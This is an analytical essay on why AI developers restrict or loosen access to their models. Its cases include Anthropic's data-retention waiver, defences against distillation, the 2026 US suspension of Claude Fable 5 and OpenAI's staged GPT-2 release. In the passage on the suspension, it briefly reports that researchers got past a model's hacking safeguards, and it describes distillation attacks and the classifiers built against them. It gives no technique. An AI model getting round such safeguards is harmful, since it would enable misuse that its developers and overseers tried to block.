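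The technical account doesn't explain why Anthropic waived retention for some customers before it had a replacement. Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but from September it let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the new system was ready. A developer waiting for a technical solution would normally have kept the old rule until the solution worked.

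Anthropic limited the waiver to these customers' internal business applications, kept its real-time classifiers running and reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement. It could therefore argue that the customers posed little risk. Stolen accounts weaken that argument, because a thief who obtains a trustworthy bank's key can use the bank's privileges.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose the waiver had a probability of 0.5 if the main cause was pressure from customers with other options, and 0.1 if it was a new technical solution. Suppose months of joint design had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 under the same two explanations. Starting from even odds, the probability that customer pressure was the main cause is then about 74%. But if the exempted customers really did pose little risk, the waiver would be less surprising under the technical explanation. If its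 probability there rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the result falls to about 53%. These numbers are guesses, but they show why it would help to investigate how Anthropic chose the eligible customers and what it thought a stolen key could do.

The two accounts also overlap. Anthropic says it looked for a solution because customers objected, and the technical work then let it change its terms. Those objections count as competition if a customer, such as a bank, could have used OpenAI's models with zero retention instead. If the bank's own rules prevented it from using any suitable model, Anthropic lost a sale but no rival gained one.

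Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, guessed on an earnings call that Anthropic would alter its stance "because they'll see it in the revenue", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. No public figures show how much revenue the June rule cost Anthropic. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* is better evidence of commercial pressure because it presents both the change in retention and a price cut of about 25% for typical work as a response to customer feedback. New safety technology would not have required the price cut. Constellation Research attributes the pressure on prices to open models and to Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta.

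Outsiders can't settle the matter by inspecting the technology either. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, when the companies described their systems in August, neither had published an independent audit or explained how software could read the data without giving the company access to it. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic never argued that its detection required a 30-day period. If an evaluation had shown that 10 days was enough, the 30-day period would need another explanation.

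### Distillation as a motive

When a leading developer sells access to its model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Rivals learn more if they see the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its answers, because their models can then imitate the method too. The developer can respond by blocking suspicious accounts or by showing every customer less of the model's output.

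Anthropic's launch safeguards for Fable 5 included a classifier for distillation requests, and the company has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. Fable 5 also writes short passages between its uses of tools, such as running a program or searching files. Anthropic now has a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrite passages of 50 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) as shorter paraphrases before customers see them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and makes another model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology.

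Anthropic tested the defence by training other models on Fable's transcripts. The paraphrases clearly reduced what these models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI also said it had dismantled an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It attributed the operation partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, cites this as evidence that limits on access protect a competitive advantage as well as the public.

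OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit if people believe their claims about distillation. A copied model takes customers from them, so they would want to stop distillation even if it were safe, and accusing a foreign rival may also win them political support. They hold nearly all the evidence, and an outsider usually can't tell whether an account belonged to a rival developer or to an ordinary customer who used the model heavily.

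Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign developers could pass its abilities on to military and surveillance agencies. The danger would spread further if those developers published the weights. The argument is plausible, but it applies only to abilities that can do serious harm, not to ordinary skills such as writing invoices.

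If Anthropic is mainly concerned about misuse, its defences should be strongest where misuse would do the most harm, whereas a concern for customers should make them strongest where customers spend the most. The test results slightly favour the commercial motive, since the protection worked clearly for coding, which businesses pay for, and less clearly for biology. But the tests also showed protection for hacking skills, and a defence that works badly may still be a sincere attempt to prevent misuse. The money and staff time Anthropic assigns to each subject would be better evidence.

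Limits on distillation should also weaken when there is little left to copy. If Anthropic kept paraphrasing Fable's reasoning after open models had caught up, neither motive would explain the practice well, and habit or some other benefit of hiding the reasoning would become more likely explanations.

### A safety policy that mentions rivals

In the retention case, the role of competition has to be inferred from Anthropic's behaviour, but the company's safety policy addresses it explicitly. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argues in the new text that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI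 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to the equilibrium in the racing model, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. It is also a rational policy for Calder in the version of the game that includes lost trust, where restricting access makes sense only if Harrow is likely to do the same.

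Such a rule might take rivals' conduct into account for two reasons. Anthropic might lose market position by pausing, which is a competitive concern, or the pause might do little for the public because less careful companies would build the same systems anyway, which is a judgment about harm. Anthropic gives the second reason. As Axios notes, it also called for a global pause in June, but that doesn't show which reason motivates it. The call is consistent with sincere concern about everyone's conduct, but a company that cared only about its own payoff would also prefer that all developers restrict access (a payoff of 3) rather than all open it (a payoff of 2).

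The revision concerns development more than access, so it isn't a reversal of access policy, but it shows how the effect of competition can disappear from the record. Once a rule takes rivals' actions into account, the company can respond to them without changing the rule again, and its next decision will look like a different result under the same rule. An analyst who studied only rule changes would see the effect of competition in February 2026 and miss it afterwards.

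### What would show that competition was the cause

Timing is the easiest evidence to find. If competition caused a reversal, a rival's move or a loss of customers should come before the decision, and the rival should be competing for the same customers. The order of announcements is less useful. Anthropic made its announcement a day after OpenAI in August 2026, but its design work had started long before.

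Two developers may also act in the same week because they are responding to the same attack or the same official, though the slower one will seem to be copying the faster. In August, both companies said that serious misuse can hide in a series of innocent-looking requests, and both had seen the break-in at Hugging Face the month before. They would have had reason to improve their monitoring at about the same time even if they had shared no customers. Both also faced a Trump administration that was working on a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed companies on a framework early that month.

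Which other developers change their access terms should depend on the cause. If the cause is a shared risk, every developer with a similar model should be affected, including those that sell to different customers. If it is a regulator, only developers under its authority should be affected, and the changes should cluster around its deadlines. If it is competition, the developers losing business should be affected, and their new terms should respond to whatever customers liked about their competitor's.

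Differences between how developers act as leaders and as followers can also help show whether competition affects access. If Calder restricts a model when it leads the market and releases an equally capable one after falling to third place, competition is a plausible explanation. Another is that the second release poses less marginal risk because better models are by then available elsewhere, but this is less plausible if those models are hosted behind strong safeguards.

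Internal documents could settle many cases. A pricing memo might compare expected revenue with and without a restriction, or a sales team might list the contracts it lost and why. These documents need to predate the decision, because a company can compile a list of unhappy customers afterwards to justify it. Anthropic's stock market listing in November should help a little because investors will now expect regular accounts, but few companies report what a single contract term cost them.

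Competition is also unlikely to explain every change in access. If developers often change access while their rivals do not, something else is influencing them. Anthropic's June rule is one example. Another came in August, when OpenAI paused some work on new models over safety concerns while Anthropic saw no current need to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In the simple game, neither company would have restricted itself alone. Either the developers expected a consequence that the game leaves out, such as a scandal or a government order, or they were willing to give up some business for safety.

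A change in OpenAI's data retention terms may yet provide a better test of whether competition led Anthropic to soften its own terms in 2026. If OpenAI began to require storage on its own servers, Anthropic could again require customers' data to be stored on Anthropic's servers without losing those customers to its main rival. If Anthropic did so without a new attack to justify the change, competition would explain the softer terms well. If it left the data with its customers, the case for the technical solution as the explanation would be stronger.

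## Expected regulation and government orders

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

Governments can also change access without issuing an order. Officials may ask a developer to hold a model back, and the developer may agree because the government could otherwise force it to. A developer may also practice anticipatory self-regulation, restricting a model before any official asks in the hope of preventing, delaying or shaping a binding rule.

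| Mechanism | What officials have done | The developer's alternative | What should end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding order | Issued an order, with penalties | Go to court or break the law | Officials or a court lift the order |
| Request backed by power | Asked, while able to order | Refuse and risk an order | Officials say they are satisfied |
| Anticipatory self-regulation | Nothing yet | Wait and see | The rule becomes unlikely |

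A government order is usually documented in a dated letter, but anticipatory self-regulation may leave no evidence outside the company. An analyst therefore needs a clear idea of when such self-regulation would make sense.

### Restricting early to avoid a rule

The standard model comes from environmental economics. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models an industry that pollutes. The companies first make a binding commitment to clean up voluntarily by some amount. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the companies lobby too, and the outcome determines how much further the companies must clean up. Then the companies produce and sell. Because they can foresee the lobbying, they may clean up just enough at the start that consumers don't find a law worth lobbying for.

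Whether voluntary restraint prevents a law depends on how much it costs campaigners to organise. As a simplified example, suppose a law would be worth $50 million to a group of campaigners and a campaign would cost them $30 million, so they would campaign. If the companies voluntarily adopted measures worth $21 million to the group, a law would add only $29 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, and the group would not campaign. If a campaign cost $60 million, the group would not campaign anyway, and the companies would have no reason to restrain themselves. If it cost only $5 million, the companies would have to concede nearly everything in the law to prevent a campaign, and might prefer to fight the law. We should therefore expect voluntary restraint mainly where opponents can organise but find it expensive.

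Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. States with more members of conservation groups per head had lower releases, even after the analysis allowed for the chance that pollution makes people join. Maxwell and colleagues treat membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. Membership could also reflect customers or employees who dislike pollution, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of that threat.

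They also find that, under certain assumptions about lobbying, companies and consumers are both better off with voluntary restraint than with a lobbying fight. But the restraint may be further from the best level for society than the law would have been.

Now suppose that restricting a model would cost Calder $20 million in lost sales, while a mandatory rule would cost it $200 million. Restricting pays when

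reduction in the chance of the rule × cost of the rule > cost of restricting

The restriction is worth its $20 million cost only if it cuts the chance of the rule by more than 10 percentage points. A 15-point cut would save an expected $30 million, and a 5-point cut would save $10 million. The calculation counts the harm the model might do only to the extent that it might alarm a legislature.

Calder may also need other developers to restrict their models. Suppose there are three developers, and each one that restricts its model cuts the chance of the rule by 5 percentage points. A developer that restricts alone pays $20 million to save $10 million. If all three restrict, each pays $20 million and saves $30 million. But if only the other two restrict, Calder saves $20 million at no cost, which is more than the $10 million it would gain by joining them. The developers therefore need an agreement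 that they can enforce. In the pollution model too, companies can prevent a law in more situations if they coordinate. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules, most of all when every company in the industry took part.

Restraint can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) show in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that if restraint fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from the companies that restrained themselves. Suppose Calder's restriction cuts the chance of a rule from 40% to 25%, but officials would then apply the rule more strictly to Calder, raising its cost from $200 million to $240 million. The lower chance saves an expected $30 million, but the stricter treatment adds an expected $10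 million. The net saving of $20 million only covers the cost of the restriction, so Calder breaks even.

Something like this may have happened to Anthropic, which had kept its earlier model Mythos Preview from general sale in April because of its hacking skills. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complaining that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had come to Washington and basically said he had created a cyber weapon. On 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Anthropic's programme for vetted users. Officials might have worried about Mythos without Anthropic's warning, but the warning gave them an easy reason to cite.

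### An order that promised not to compel

In the spring of 2026, official policy still leaned against mandatory rules. The White House had planned for Trump to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already on flights. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from Sacks, who reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The draft order included a 90-day window for reviewing a model before release.

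On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order with a shorter window. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls this version scaled-back. Under the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing.

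The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and public release could come much later. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that this could give the government indefinite control of the market if companies sign up. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how many procedures it sets up, including a government-managed review window.

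A developer reading section 3(c) on 2 June could reasonably have thought the government was unlikely to recall a model already on sale. The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, but Commerce used a different power after ten days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
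| 11 June | Amazon's concerns reach the White House |
| 12 June | Commerce issues its directive; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against hacking requests. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on the Thursday. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it could lose money by causing alarm, which makes it more likely that the warning reflected real concern. But Amazon may not have volunteered the warning. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's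 AI model* cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, NDTV reports, and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the national cyber director took part. An Anthropic source gave a different impression in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and wouldn't explain the threat.

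The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic required government approval before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could have access, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Fortune (2026). The requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Under US export rules, giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export." Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

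By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. The directive didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and without a way to check nationality, cutting off Americans too was the only prompt way to comply. Their loss of access is therefore better classed as a result of the order than as the company's own choice.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company conceded that no developer could make a model immune to every jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release anything new.

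Sacks replied on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the problem, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior officials called the controls a last resort. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a senior official who attributed the controls to Anthropic's handling of the problem, which he said had damaged the government's trust.

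The official complains more about Anthropic's conduct than about its model. If the danger had been the government's only reason to act, that reason would have remained even if Amodei had been more accommodating, unless the government thought a cooperative company would have fixed the problem within days.

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, the suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had never raised this with the company. If officials did suspect this, it would explain a ban on foreign users better than the bypass does, because an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well. No official has published the evidence.

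Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic about the facts. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer and now at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the government's action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Stamos and his colleagues work in an industry that uses these models, but several of the models Anthropic compared with Fable were public, so others could have repeated the tests.

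### Why access returned

Mythos 5 came back before Fable, although it has fewer safeguards. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that work with Anthropic had brought "significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could have access to Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies qualified. Officials lifted the controls on both models four days after Lutnick wrote. Returning Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models.

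The model itself was the same on 1 July as on 12 June. Other things had changed:

| | 12 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| The reported technique | Got past Fable's safeguards | A new classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases |
| Harmless requests blocked | Many | More, especially in routine coding |
| Anthropic's evidence on other models | Claimed that others could find the same flaws | Reported tests of at least eight other models |
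| Anthropic's promises to the government | Existing work on testing before release | Four wider commitments |

The evidence in the third row could have lowered the government's estimate of marginal risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the company's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code that demonstrated a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. But Anthropic had made this argument in the first hours, and officials had rejected it. New knowledge can explain the return only if the later tests convinced officials, who never publicly withdrew their original claim.

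The new classifier is a better candidate because the government had stated its condition beforehand. Sacks had said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. Anthropic then produced a fix for the reported technique, and Fable returned.

The fix does not seem to have made the public much safer. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, blocking it removed almost no danger. If the government was right to see a serious threat, a classifier trained on one technique does little against the next one. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the government's own testers thought that of the old safeguards, the change was too small to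 explain why Fable was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. However, we have CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic.

Anthropic promised officials wider early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside teams and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work. Lutnick, announcing the approval of Fable, wrote of ensuring "alignment across the US Government", a phrase that fits a political settlement better than the repair of a classifier. Bove points out that Anthropic's planned listing would suffer if investors feared that the government could switch off its products at will.

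Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what steps had satisfied the officials. They also report that Amodei took little part in the talks, while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks said Amodei's limited role reduced friction. The measured risk probably changed too little to explain why officials lifted the controls. The fix gave them a reason they could defend in public, and the commitments gave them something they wanted for future models. Anthropic announced both on the same day, so we can't separate their effects. Dates from the negotiation would help. If engineers had finished the classifier on 20 June and officials withheld approval until Anthropic signed a promise of early access, the promise mattered more.

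The government ordered the suspension, so it was not a reversal of Anthropic's access policy. But when Fable returned on 1 July, its safeguards were stricter than at launch. Anthropic was not legally required to adopt them, but it did so while officials were still blocking its product.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a request with two reasons

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models, led by one called Sol, to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the administration its plans and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". Officials approved the roughly 20 customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). On 9 July, after the administration agreed, OpenAI opened the model to everyone.

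In the same post, OpenAI said it had also chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release because of the jump in Sol's abilities and the uncertainty left by benchmarks, which can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. Sol had not crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, it had found bugs but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own.

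Both reasons can be true, and each also served the company. Citing the request shifted the blame for an unpopular delay, while citing the uncertainty made OpenAI look as if it was still making its own decisions. Uncertainty explains the safeguards and perhaps some kind of phased release, but not why OpenAI gave the government its list of partners or why a model below the company's own threshold needed official approval. It explains even less why OpenAI objected in the same post that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

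Suppose OpenAI had a 50% chance of making that objection if the request was the main cause of the narrow preview, and a 10% chance if its own uncertainty was. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, the objection raises the probability that the request was the main cause to about 83%. These numbers are guesses, but it is hard to imagine a company complaining so pointedly about a restriction it had wanted anyway. We would most like to see the release plan that OpenAI showed to officials, because if it already began with 20 customers, the request changed very little.

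The case also shows how an order against one company can affect another. Suppose officials ask Calder for a two-week delay that would cost it $20 million, while an order would cost it $200 million. If Calder thinks refusing would raise the chance of an order by only 5 percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is $10 million, so it refuses. Then its rival Harrow refuses a similar request and loses its best model to an order the same evening. If Calder now puts the added chance at 50 points, the expected cost of refusing rises to $100 million, and it would accept the delay even though its own model hasn't changed. A count of formal orders therefore understates government influence over access.

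OpenAI also had its own reasons to stay on good terms with officials. Quartz (2026) reports that it was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the approval on television as a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He had also told employees that OpenAI didn't consider the arrangement sustainable. Because he had less reason to be flattering when speaking to staff, that remark is a better guide to whether OpenAI would have chosen the arrangement itself.

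OpenAI had announced on 26 June that it would widen access within weeks, so the opening on 9 July isn't a reversal. The narrow initial release would count as a tightening under pressure if OpenAI had originally planned a broader one, as the request to stagger the release implies.

### The accord and the European powers

By the autumn, developers had to anticipate the actions of at least two quite different governments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement with an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord creates no licence and doesn't settle who may use a model, but it resembles the industry-wide programmes that did most to weaken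 support for strict rules in the pollution experiments. A company might sign to weaken that support, or because refusing an invitation from the president looked risky after June.

The European Union relies on a statute, the AI Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the developers' duties with fines, and in serious cases it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. RUSI contrasts this published law with the American threshold, whose criteria are classified.

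A company that fears the AI Office can read its duties and prepare the documents and tests they require. If it fears Commerce instead, it doesn't know where the line is, so it has more reason to offer general goodwill, such as early access and free computing for government testers. Anthropic's commitments of 30 June look like an example of this. RUSI adds that without a common standard, each developer may have to bargain with Washington on its own, and that a company already in trouble has little leverage to refuse.

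A government can also frighten developers even if it has no consistent view of risk. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the bureau that stopped Fable had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China, according to CyberScoop. He called the administration's approach ad hoc and transactional. If he is right, developers will find it harder to predict which restrictions would satisfy officials. They may then restrict access too much, or decide that voluntary restraint doesn't benefit them.

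### Evidence that regulation was the cause

A government request requires contact with officials before the decision, but such contact is weak evidence of a request because the large developers are in contact with governments all the time. Anthropic, for example, says that by the end of June it had worked with the US government for ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's order. An analyst needs to know what officials asked for, and whether the company had planned something else until they asked. Anticipatory self-regulation doesn't require contact. Evidence for it would be a lawyer's memo or a board paper that estimates the chance of a rule and how the restriction might change that chance.

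Differences between jurisdictions are often easier to observe. A developer that hosts its model can restrict it in one country and not in another, and if the restriction matches the limits of a legal power, regulation is a strong candidate for the cause. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations, and as of 9 July it was still limited to a narrow set of them. A British hospital with good security would have been no riskier a user than many of those organisations, so estimates of harm don't explain the pattern well. Comparing countries can miss real cases, though. Commerce's directive covered only foreign nationals, but on 13 June Fable was unavailable everywhere.

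A developer that restricts a model to prevent a rule should loosen the restriction when the rule becomes unlikely. The cancelled signing on 21 May is a small test of this. A developer that had held a model back because of the draft order would have had a reason to release it that afternoon, and a reason to hesitate again after 2 June. But twelve days is short for a product launch, so if a developer did nothing in between, that is only weak evidence about its motives. A bill that dies in committee and is not revived would be a better test. If a developer kept its restriction after that, it would suggest that the restriction was based on a harm estimate or a norm.

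The details of draft rules can be better evidence of a developer's motives than their dates. Suppose Calder had promised in mid-May to give officials 90 days with each new model, then cut this to 30 days in the first week of June, the same week that the official draft made the same change. Calder's estimate of the harm is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in that same week. If Calder had seen the draft, the match would be nearly conclusive evidence that it was responding to the expected rule. When a draft has leaked, an analyst can often establish that companies had the chance to see it.

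None of these tests fully separates the effect of regulation from the developer's own concern about harm, because a government may act on the same danger that worries the developer. In June, for example, officials and OpenAI were both looking at Sol's hacking abilities. Cases where the developer and the government disagree, as Anthropic and Commerce did over Fable, are the most useful because the developer's own estimate of the danger can't explain what it did.

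### Do companies ask for rules that suit them?

Critics suspect that some developers want regulation rather than hoping to avoid it, because strict rules can keep smaller rivals out. According to Jones Walker, Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering. On this view, a company restricts its own models to make the danger look real, then lobbies for a law that it can afford to comply with but smaller rivals can't.

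Anthropic's defenders can point out that it asked for a government power that could stop its own products. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory tests of the most capable models, and for the government to block or reverse releases that failed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. When Commerce stopped Anthropic's products, the company still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and it repeated its call for binding rules on the day the controls ended.

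This reply has some force, but a rule can hurt a company and still benefit it overall. Suppose a testing law would cost Calder $200 million but drive away enough competitors to bring it $250 million in new business. Calder would gain $50 million from the law, even though it might one day block Calder's own model. Anthropic had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before Fable's launch, so it might pass a test of safeguards more cheaply than a rival that had spent less. On 12 June it also asked for a transparent process grounded in technical facts, which would have made that day's order much harder to issue. A statute could therefore protect a company in Anthropic's position from officials as well as constrain it.

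A company's comments on particular clauses are better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general. A developer seeking protection from rivals would favour fixed costs that only large companies can bear, and tests that it already passes. A developer mainly worried about harm would accept a threshold that its next model might fail, and exemptions for small competitors whose models pose little danger. Anthropic's comments on a draft bill, and any amendments it requested in private, would show which kind of rule it wanted.

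## Open weights at OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek

The US government could stop Claude Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic could switch off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so any change of policy can only affect its next model. OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have all changed their policies on publishing weights. They are useful to compare because they make money in different ways. OpenAI sells access to its models, Meta sells advertising, and DeepSeek sells cheap access to its main models, which anyone may also download.

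### GPT-2 and the 264 days

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the largest one to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

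| Date in 2019 | Largest weights published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Promised to discuss its strategy again in six months |
| 3 May | 355 million | Described a staged release and shared larger versions with partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month review |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published its findings on misuse |

GPT-2 is the standard example of a staged release, but OpenAI described the stages only in May 2019, after the first one, and gave no dates. The releases from May onward followed that plan, so they were not reversals. OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full model is harder to classify. It was a change of practice, because OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2's predecessor in 2018. But OpenAI had already warned in its 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our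 traditional publishing in the future". The warning included no threshold, so we can't tell whether OpenAI changed its rule in February or applied an existing one to a stronger model.

By November, OpenAI had evidence about the risk from outside researchers and its own work. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low a rate to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone was doing it.

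These results confirmed that people could use the model to do harm, but gave little sign that they would. The monitoring was also weaker evidence than it seems, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of that time, and a competent state agency doesn't discuss its plans in public forums. OpenAI had a better reason to publish after August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer science graduates, published their own copy of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. After that, withholding the original could do little to protect the public.

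From the first day, critics had attacked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, objected on grounds of openness, accusing OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Others thought withholding the model did little to reduce risk because any well-funded group could copy it. If the openness objection had persuaded OpenAI, we would expect it to have published soon after the criticism peaked in February. Instead, it released the model in stages over nearly nine months as evidence came in, which fits a revised estimate of harm better.

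Competition doesn't explain the November release well. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm in March and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in July, so it had more reason to keep the model to itself in November than in February.

### GPT-3 and the commercial turn

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. In June it opened a hosted API to selected users but did not publish the weights. OpenAI gave three reasons when it announced the API: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most people to run, and hosting would let it respond to misuse.

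GPT-3's size explains why few people would have used the weights, but not why OpenAI withheld them. The risk of misuse is a better explanation, since GPT-3 wrote more convincingly than GPT-2 and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't predict how people would use the new model. Hosting therefore had option value, in the sense used earlier. But the same had been true of GPT-2, and OpenAI had dealt with it by releasing that model in stages and watching for abuse. It didn't announce a staged release of GPT-3's weights.

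OpenAI's release policy itself changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under the earlier policy, OpenAI would have published small versions of GPT-3 first and then larger ones unless it found serious misuse, whereas the later policy would have led it to host GPT-2 and charge for access. The new policy covered its leading language models but not everything it made. In 2022, for example, it published the weights of Whisper, a speech recognition model.

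The main difference between November 2019 and June 2020 was that OpenAI now had a product. In September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology. Fear of misuse could explain why OpenAI licensed the technology to only one careful company, but not why it promised to withhold it from other careful companies.

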